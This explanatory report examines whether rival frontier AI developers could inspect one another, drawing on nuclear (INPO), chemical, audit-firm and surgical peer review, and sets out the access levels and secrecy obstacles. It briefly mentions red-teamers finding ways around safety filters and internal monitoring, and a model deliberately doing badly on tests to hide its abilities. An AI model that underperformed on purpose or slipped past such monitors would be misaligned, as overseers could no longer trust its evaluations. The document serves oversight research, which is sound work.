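# Peer monitoring among rival frontier AI developers and the barrier of trade secrecy

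## What is peer monitoring, and what would one AI developer have to show another?

Peer monitoring is any arrangement in which firms in an industry check one another's conduct. The best-known case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its review teams include staff from other companies' plants. Peer review is the narrower term for a structured inspection by such a team.

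Nothing comparable exists among frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether it could exist depends largely on what an inspector would need to see and who else would learn what the inspector saw.

Some other kinds of oversight resemble peer monitoring. In information sharing, for example, firms choose what to tell one another, and nobody checks it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme that works this way in its voluntary form. Developers would report test results, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to governments, outside experts and each other, and only those that contributed reports would receive any from their competitors. The paper lists misreporting, deliberate or not, among the expected problems.

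An independent audit is an inspection by an outside body that does not compete with the firm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of such outside scrutiny, in which David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a government inspection, public officials are the outside inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The government testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

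In peer monitoring, by contrast, the monitor works for a competitor, which accounts for most of the approach's promise and nearly all of its difficulty.

### Why an industry would police itself

Customers, insurers and regulators often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm costs the others too. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this effect in the American chemical industry. They tracked the share prices of other chemical firms over the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, an average accident took about 0.3 percent off the value of firms in the same line of business. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, and in the years that followed the average loss was about 1.1 percent. That is roughly what the firms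 responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole period.

INPO's founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, made the same point: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

The chemical figures need some care, because share prices move for many reasons and the statistical models explain only one or two percent of the variation. The spillover also shrank to almost nothing after the industry launched a joint safety programme, although earlier studies had found that the programme's members cut pollution no faster than other firms. A shared reputation gives rivals a reason to act together, but they may work on public relations rather than safety.

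It also does not stop any one firm from cutting corners. Suppose five developers would each lose $2 billion if any of them caused a serious accident, and that a $50 million precaution would lower one firm's chance of causing one by one percentage point. The precaution saves the industry $100 million in expected losses, but the firm that pays for it saves only $20 million. If that firm counts only its own losses, it will not take the precaution, and its competitors can reason the same way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects this free-rider problem to be strong in AI, where company leaders fear falling behind more than any other danger.

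If several developers each decide alone whether a system is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it rises with their number, even if all of them mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout concludes that the firms need some way to police each other or share what they know, though Trout prefers compulsory insurance, ideally through an insurer that the developers own together. Trout argues by analogy with nuclear power and other industries because, as Trout concedes, AI had not yet had an accident of the kind in question.

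Monitoring matters because developers' promises to take precautions mean little if nobody can see whether they keep them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and groundwater, and found that they could protect the resource without an outside authority when they could negotiate rules, observe one another's compliance (peer monitoring) and enforce the rules.

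Peer monitors would also bring expertise. Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and many of them work for the developers or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours independent auditors but admits that banning everyone with such a stake could leave too few qualified people. An engineer who has built a monitoring system at one company will know where to look for weaknesses in another's. Unlike an accountant, that engineer will also recognise a valuable idea on sight.

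### What a frontier developer does, and what it promises

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through a computer program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer then evaluates the model, checking among other things whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Employees may use the model in their own work for some time before it is released to the public, if it is released at all. Release usually comes with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that block dangerous answers. Throughout this process, the company has to protect the weights from theft, because anyone who copies them has the model.

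Developers make most of their promises about this process in safety frameworks, which are published statements of which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The basic promise is that if a model has one of these capabilities, the company will apply stronger protections or hold the model back. By default, the company runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

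Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, is the part of its work that outsiders see least. Some writers count only models that nobody outside the company can use, but Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. Their definition suits an inspection better, because a model with access to the company's training systems can do damage there whether or not it is available to the public.

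*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of internal deployment, found that there appeared to be no rules for it. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, but the law does not specify what information about the models the summaries must include. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies get no complaints pushing them to fix flaws in internal systems, as they tend to with public products.

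### What an inspector might see

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of access that a company could give an auditor, from public documents to model weights. The kinds that matter most when the inspector works for a rival fall into six levels, ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

The lowest level of access is to the model's public outputs. A competitor can already type questions into a released model and read the answers. Only this can check claims about the product customers actually use, such as that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, because a copy prepared for inspectors might behave differently. Auditors call this black-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

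A model that refuses to help with a serious cyberattack may still be able to. To find out, the inspector needs a version with some safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues describe a basic audit with this access, which would typically last a few weeks and, on their very rough estimate, cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would miss abilities that only skilled and patient testing brings out, and the auditors would accept much of what the company said without checking it. The inspecting rival would also see what the model can do without those safeguards, perhaps before release.

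The developer would next have to show its full evaluation results. Developers publish summaries of their tests, but the complete record includes the prompts, the scoring rules, the model's answers and any runs the summary left out. An inspector needs that record to check whether the company reported its results fairly rather than picking the flattering ones. Auditors working at this depth would also rerun a sample of the tests, and the audit would take several months and cost around $1 million or more. A competitor could learn from the same files, in detail, where the model is strong and weak.

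None of this reveals much about what happens inside the company. If a developer claims that a human expert reviews every change its models make to its training code, the evidence is in its internal deployment records and incident logs, which show what tasks the models perform, how long they run without anyone steering them, who approved their changes and what went wrong. Charnock and colleagues warn that such details could reveal how a company organises its research, and that figures on computing use could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They think developers can manage most of the risk by publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties. This works less well for peer monitoring, because the third party would be a competitor.

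The next level above the logs is the security architecture, meaning the access controls, network design and monitoring that protect the weights. An inspector has to see these defences, and preferably try to break them, to check the claim that a dishonest employee could not steal the model. Rein did something similar during three weeks at Anthropic, though on only part of the company's systems. The main worry about disclosure here is security rather than commercial value, because a detailed account of the defences would help any thief who got hold of it. Each additional reader, even an honest one, therefore adds some risk.

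The most sensitive things a developer could show are its training methods and weights. If a company says that it kept papers on dangerous biology out of its training data, only the data and the records of how the company selected it can confirm that. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that access to the weights lets an auditor retrain the model, attack it in stronger ways and study its inner workings. Such access may also help to catch a model that deliberately does badly on tests. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A rival developer, unlike an academic auditor, has the computers and staff to do so.

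How much access an inspector needs depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits with limited access can find mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to find deliberate deception. Ruling out deception would take years of continuous access, including to the weights, the training data and the records of all computing use, at several million dollars a year. They judged in January 2026 that audits with this much access were very difficult at best. This is a particular problem for peer monitoring, because competitors have more reason than most to suspect one another of cheating. They would therefore want the access that companies are least willing to give them.

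The order of the rungs is debatable. Kolt and colleagues would let developers share test results, incidents, safeguards and even security standards with one another, while information about training runs would go only to governments. They also concede that this division is hard to maintain. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safety measure that also makes the model a better product.

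### The three obstacles

An inspector from a rival company would learn trade secrets and could not forget them after returning to work. Antitrust law restricts the information competitors may share and the agreements they may make, and a safety programme run by competitors involves a good deal of both. There is also no body to send inspection teams, set the standard they check against and keep their findings confidential.

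A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A recipe, a customer list or a method of training a model can be a trade secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives no protection against someone who works out the same thing independently. Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition, such as rivals fixing prices or dividing up customers.

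AI companies already have an organisation that might grow into the missing body. It is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety and security. Trout thinks it could be the start of mutual policing but has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests why that gap matters. It compares four ways of governing AI models once they are in use and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. This is the only one of the four under which some of the safeguards could not work at all, because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for the results. The rating does not apply to a consortium that set up accredited laboratories or brought in independent auditors, which could do better.

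## How do INPO's peer reviews work, and do they make nuclear plants safer?

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". American nuclear operators founded INPO that December as a non-profit company. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

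The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO measures them against standards that often go further and that its members help to write. INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO has 22 members, which are the companies it inspects. Its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from their dues, which are based on how many sites and reactors each company has. Its board consists of chief executives of member companies and INPO's own chief executive.

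Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the nuclear industry changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Officials told Rees that before then, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". According to Rees, the utilities united because they saw the unsafe ones among them as a threat. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation and presents it as a surprising success.

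### One review, step by step

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) described INPO's reviews in *Changing Business as Usual* because it wanted a similar body for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and another third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company under review.

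A review took five or six weeks. The team spent the first two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site examining operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, among other areas. Inspectors watched control-room crews handle emergencies on a simulator and, when the timing allowed, watched a reactor start up or shut down. They also assessed leadership and how well staff used lessons from other plants. INPO discouraged a checklist approach, and its reports were not written as checklists.

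A letter from the NRC (1994) to a US senator summarises what an INPO team found when it reviewed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in January 1993. Shift supervisors had bypassed their assistants when giving orders in simulated emergencies. The plant had been late in reporting equipment failures to INPO's shared database, and had left some out. Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of accidental overexposures elsewhere. Most of these findings concern working habits, which someone who does the same job at another plant is well placed to notice.

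After the visit, the team spent a week writing its report and perhaps another reviewing it with INPO's president. The company's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the team often adds impressions based on intuition at this meeting, so that the company can look into a problem before it affects the plant's performance. The company must then address each weakness, and INPO checks that it has.

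INPO also scores each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every plant's score. Any executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of all the conference guests, INPO named and congratulated only the plants that scored 1.

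INPO changed the schedule in 2021. Teams of 18 to 25 people still carry out full reviews, but a smaller visit now takes place between them, at the two-year mark. The core team for this visit has four people, only one of them a peer from another company, and INPO adds more people if the plant's performance warrants it. Between visits, INPO staff follow performance data from every plant. Well-run plants therefore see fewer peers than they used to, though INPO still expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

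The full reviews now follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international counterpart to INPO. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, and that centre's members include companies in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. WANO and the International Atomic Energy Agency each review new reactors before they start up. An industry working group wrote WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) to guide operators through both reviews. INPO shares many of its standards and event reports with WANO, but American export controls have reduced what it can send.

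### Why companies act on the results

INPO is a private company and cannot order a plant to close. Much of its influence comes from the meeting of chief executives. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the meeting got the industry's top executives "focused on the poor performer". The other executives can also lend a struggling plant their own experts.

If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill commission that during INPO's first 15 years it had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they fixed particular safety problems (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

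Bad scores also cost operators money. Operators insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, which charges lower premiums for plants with top scores. In 2010 the insurer's staff could look at the scores in INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO's members have since told INPO to give the insurer copies of the full reports.

A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and might lose its insurance. By 2011 no company had tried. The oil spill commission calls the financial incentive tremendous, though it doesn't give the difference in premiums.

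The NRC backs up INPO's reviews. INPO first tells a company about any breach of federal rules and leaves the company to report it to the NRC. If the company does not, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures work together. According to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA, an INPO review in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding. INPO was not satisfied with the response from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, so it arranged further inspections and meetings and sent more letters. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having rubber-band fights.

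TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". When INPO visited again that October, it found little sign that anyone had held Philadelphia Electric's senior managers to account. The company then sent the NRC a restart plan, which an industry panel assembled by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

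The oil spill commission treats this as the moment when the industry learned how much power INPO had, which is fair as far as the executives are concerned. But Peach Bottom kept running for more than two years after INPO's warning, until the government ordered it to shut down. Peer pressure had much more effect once the owner needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant.

### Why the reports are secret, and who objects

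INPO gives a plant's report to the company that runs it and posts the general lessons on a members' website without the plant's name. Members promise not to pass reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant employees will speak frankly to a reviewer only if they trust that the information will stay private and be used to improve the plant.

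The main legal challenge to this secrecy came from the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen. It concerned INPO's reports on incidents and their causes rather than its plant reviews. Like the reviews, these reports depend on candid comments from employees. INPO had been sharing them with the NRC since 1982 on condition that the NRC did not release them without INPO's consent.

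Critical Mass asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens government records to the public with some exceptions. The NRC refused in 1984, and Critical Mass sued. The trial court twice ruled that the reports could stay secret, but an appeals panel overturned both rulings.

In August 1992 the full D.C. Circuit, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The deciding issue was the Act's exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the court's earlier test, information counted as confidential if its release was likely to cause the supplier substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

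The court kept that test for information that the government requires. It held that information a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

The ruling protected INPO's arrangement because INPO gave its reports to the NRC voluntarily. If the government had required them, the NRC would have had to pass the harder test to keep them secret.

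In December 1993, Public Citizen compared INPO's reviews of 56 facilities with the NRC's public assessments and reported numerous disparities. It said the NRC's assessment of Davis-Besse omitted three of INPO's five findings and contradicted the other two. This suggested that the industry knew of weaknesses that people living near the plants could not read about.

The NRC replied that its assessments summed up 12 to 24 months of inspections, whereas INPO listed everything it had found in a two-week visit, and said that the two agreed about the plant overall. But the NRC admitted that a supervisor who should have read INPO's review of Davis-Besse had not, and that it had found similar lapses at other sites. This weakens one argument for keeping the reports secret, that the regulator reads them on the public's behalf.

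The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

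INPO argues that if outsiders misused its reports, members would tell it less and it could not be as blunt about what they need to improve. This is a good reason to keep interviews and detailed findings private, but a weaker reason to withhold the score, since a number from 1 to 5 does not reveal who said what. Publishing scores could still do harm if it made reviewers reluctant to give bad ones.

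### Are the plants safer?

American nuclear plants run much better than they did in the 1980s. A typical reactor then produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible output, according to World Nuclear News. INPO now puts the industry's median capability factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant is available to produce, above 93 percent. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

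Output mainly measures reliability, but the safety figures have improved too. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it called collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. In its ratings for 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

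Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating events from their 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants without peer review to compare against. The accident that led to INPO's founding also brought demands for stricter regulation, and owners had their own financial reasons to avoid breakdowns. Serious accidents are so rare that even decades without one would not prove much. The NRC's ratings are not a fully separate check either, because the agency uses operating data that INPO collects.

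INPO's campaigns on particular problems provide slightly better evidence about whether its reviews work. Between 1999 and 2003, for example, the number of serious failures in plants' main generators doubled. INPO began sending specialists to review generators in 2004 and stopped after performance improved. The timing suggests that the visits helped. But unusually bad years are often followed by better ones anyway, and plants already had a strong incentive to repair their generators because they can't produce electricity without them.

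### What the reviews missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten into the steel, which is one of the main barriers against a release of radiation. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004). The plant stayed shut for two years.

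None of the five findings in INPO's January 1993 review concerned corrosion. Three are described above, and the other two were about the accuracy of the plant's radiation measurements and the training of its workers. INPO thought none of the five serious enough for the summary at the front of its report, which mentioned only strengths. But the review took place nine years before the corrosion was discovered, so it cannot show whether later teams missed warning signs. INPO does not publish those teams' reports.

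The failures in the meantime are more worrying for peer review, because they were of the kind INPO had existed for more than twenty years to prevent. Plants had seen boric acid corrosion before, and the industry had circulated information about it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that staff had "failed to correctly apply key industry information". Staff knew that the tubes would crack one day, but their plant was fairly new and they expected to hear of cracks at other plants first. In its working notes, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), an NRC task force blamed both the regulator and the industry for failing to learn from earlier cases.

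The NRC, the plant's regulator, also failed. It had allowed Davis-Besse to postpone the shutdown in which the plant would have inspected the tubes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) described the episode as the NRC's new oversight system at its worst. Having two sets of inspectors helps only if they make different mistakes, and INPO and the NRC had overlooked the same evidence. In 2003 INPO began a programme of specialist visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

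### Did it depend on local monopolies?

A common explanation for INPO's success is that its members were not really competitors. When they founded it, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region and charged prices that state regulators set. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Georgia. If that is why INPO worked, its example is of little use to companies that compete for the same customers.

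Electricity deregulation tested this explanation. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose income depended on the market price of power. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal rule. On various measures, safety improved after the sales, and the plants produced more electricity.

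Hausman put the result more cautiously in a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), saying that safety did not decline and may have improved. A likely reason is that a shut reactor has no electricity to sell, so managers in a competitive market try hard to avoid incidents.

The study does not show that INPO caused the improvement. INPO reviewed both groups of plants, so the comparison cancels out any effect it had on both. Hausman also did not measure how much operators told one another. The evidence on that comes mostly from INPO, which writes in its chapter of the NRC report that operators still share experience and help one another even where they now compete. All of them have remained members, although the insurer would make leaving expensive.

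So INPO's members did not need regional monopolies to keep inspecting one another, though monopolies may have made it easier to start. They had been doing inspections for nearly twenty years when competition arrived, and the insurance arrangements supported the practice.

The product probably mattered more. One company's electricity is the same as another's, and American plants use a small number of well-known reactor designs. An engineer who visits a rival's plant and learns a better way to maintain a pump can save their own company money, but can't use it to offer customers better electricity. The commercially sensitive information is mostly about the power market, and INPO's members keep that to themselves. In AI, by contrast, a developer could use what its inspectors learned at a rival directly in its own product.

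## Has peer inspection worked among direct competitors?

Chemical companies, audit firms and heart surgeons have each tried to police competitors in their own market. The audit firms are the closest parallel to AI developers, because a handful of them competed for the same large clients and sent their own staff to inspect each other. The chemical companies' programme had no inspectors at first, so it is a test of what peer pressure can do alone.

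### Chemical companies without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster and its effect on public opinion. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent. The association required all its members to take part in the programme.

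*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's first decade. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters from emergency planning to dealing with suppliers. The codes specified what companies should work on but set no pollution targets, so a company that had to reduce its waste could, in principle, do so by using less office paper.

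Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No other company or outside party was required to check it. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year where companies could share information and put pressure on those that had fallen behind.

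To see whether this reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that factories must send to the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

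King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left the programme, so it may have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than other companies did. Or the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members and led them to clean up, a benefit that would make members look worse by comparison.

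A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that companies chose whether to join. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and its statistical method relied on factors that make a company more likely to join but do not themselves change how much a plant pollutes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found self-regulation counter-productive, which slightly overstates how negative King and Lenox's result was. They also cite research that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective.

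Membership could make a company worse. If good and bad companies can both claim membership, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a careless company faces less pressure than it would alone. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. Any AI safety club that let developers join based on their own reports would run this risk.

The industry eventually introduced outside checks. By October 2002 it was answering critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they measure the programme when companies still assessed their own compliance. King has since written, in the Tuck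 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that this research helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. That is encouraging, but King has an interest in thinking so, and better checking does not necessarily reduce pollution.

### Auditors who chose their own inspectors

Audit firms check the accounts that companies show to investors. After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, set up a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. By 2001 it had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 listed companies. Each firm had a review every three years.

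An audit firm could ask the institute to appoint a review team, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm to do the whole review (Hilary and Lennox, 2005, *The credibility of self-regulation*). Of the 1,001 reviews Hilary and Lennox studied, 914 were of the last kind. The institute barred two firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had broken the rule.

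Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. They assessed whether the firm had sound quality controls and followed them, but did not redo the audits. A firm with no significant weaknesses got a clean report. If the weaknesses were significant but not serious, the report listed them but was still "unmodified". Serious problems led to a modified report, and very serious ones to an adverse report. Unlike INPO's plant reviews, these reports were public.

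A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, oversaw the system. Its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) shows that this oversight was substantive. The board's staff spent about 700 hours following one review of Arthur Andersen, for example, and more than 400 on a review of Ernst & Young.

Smaller firms did face consequences. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the profession's peer review committee told firms 137 times to bring in an outside consultant, and arranged 476 times for someone to oversee a firm's internal monitoring. In December 2001, a disciplinary panel expelled a firm that had not made the changes it promised after an adverse report.

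The largest firms fared much better. A US Senate committee found that in 25 years the system had never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm, according to CMA Australia's *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog*. In the last full round, Ernst & Young did give a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, one of the 13 largest firms. But McGladrey was not one of the Big Five (Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), and none of the faulty audits was of a listed company.

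The best-known review is Deloitte's 2001 review of Andersen. It was almost finished when Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, announced that it would correct four years of its accounts. Deloitte then extended its review to other audits by the Houston office responsible for Enron, and to Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved. It did not look at the Enron audits because the rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

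Deloitte examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte had some criticisms, including of Andersen's record-keeping and its communication with clients' audit committees. But Deloitte's overall opinion was unmodified, and the oversight board's staff agreed with it. By the time Andersen announced the result, Enron had filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

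In Deloitte's defence, the review was meant to judge Andersen's system of controls, and the oversight board noted in its report that a favourable review gives no assurance about any single audit. But a rule that excludes audits under litigation stops reviewers from examining the audits most likely to be bad.

Auditors seem to have been too lenient when inspecting their competitors, even though a damning report could have sent clients to the inspecting firm. CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, described a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. The report concluded that reviews of Big Five firms turned up major mistakes that the final assessments often ignored. The oversight board itself acknowledged that "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours" was a common cynical view of peer review.

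The ban on mutual reviews was weak protection among only five firms. A Big Five firm that wrote a severe report could expect a review from one of the other four before long, even if not from the firm it had criticised. Firms also chose their own reviewers. In 2000 an expert panel recommended telling reviewers that their main client was the oversight board, as the public's representative. The profession's peer review committee refused.

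The board also could not force the large firms to cooperate. In January 2000 the SEC revealed that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. The board began to look for similar problems at other firms, but in May the profession's representatives cut off the money for this work. The board later agreed to do a more limited check of the Big Five. It asked them for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in January 2002, when it voted to disband. The immediate reason for the vote was that the SEC had planned a new system of regulation without consulting the board.

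Hilary and Lennox provide the best defence of peer review. They counted the listed clients that audit firms gained and lost in the year after each report. Firms with clean reports gained 3.5 percent on balance, while those with modified or adverse reports lost 6.8 percent. There was no such pattern in the year before the reports came out. The changes were also linked to weaknesses that clients could not have seen, which suggests that clients learned something new from the reports.

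However, this evidence comes mostly from small firms. At least half the firms in the sample had no more than one listed client, and Hilary and Lennox excluded Andersen because its review coincided with the Enron scandal. A small firm and its reviewer from another state may have had little to fear from each other. Peer review could therefore have worked for hundreds of small firms but failed for the five that audited most of the biggest companies.

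The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended peer review for auditors of listed companies and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects those auditors with its own staff. Auditors with only private clients continued to review one another.

Public inspectors also interview staff and read files, and firms know in advance that they are coming, so Hilary and Lennox warned that firms might still hide problems. The largest firms' results improved so much between the 2024 and 2025 inspection rounds that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the change astonishing. Fewer recorded faults can mean better audits or gentler inspection, and outsiders have few ways to tell which.

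### Surgeons in one another's operating theatres

In 1986 the US government published death rates among older patients at 5,500 hospitals. Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont thought the figures were unfair, because some hospitals treat sicker people than others. The next year they formed the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group to collect their own data and prove the government wrong. Sipkoff reports in *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* that they found the government more right than wrong.

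In the surgeons' first 3,000 or so coronary bypass operations, death rates differed widely even after the surgeons adjusted for how ill the patients were. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 percent across hospitals and from 2.2 to 9.3 percent across surgeons, according to *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020).

In 1990 and 1991 the group began sending hospitals and surgeons their results, training staff in ways to improve quality, and arranging visits between hospitals. During a visit, a team stood in another hospital's operating theatre and watched everything, including where the nurses stood and how they prepared the drips. The visitors then told their hosts what they had seen and asked questions. Afterwards they wrote a report meant to describe rather than criticise.

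These conversations could turn up things that nobody had thought to measure. On one visit, a heart-lung machine technician suggested that changes in patients' blood counts during surgery might affect survival. The group's data showed that they did, and its hospitals changed how far they let the count fall.

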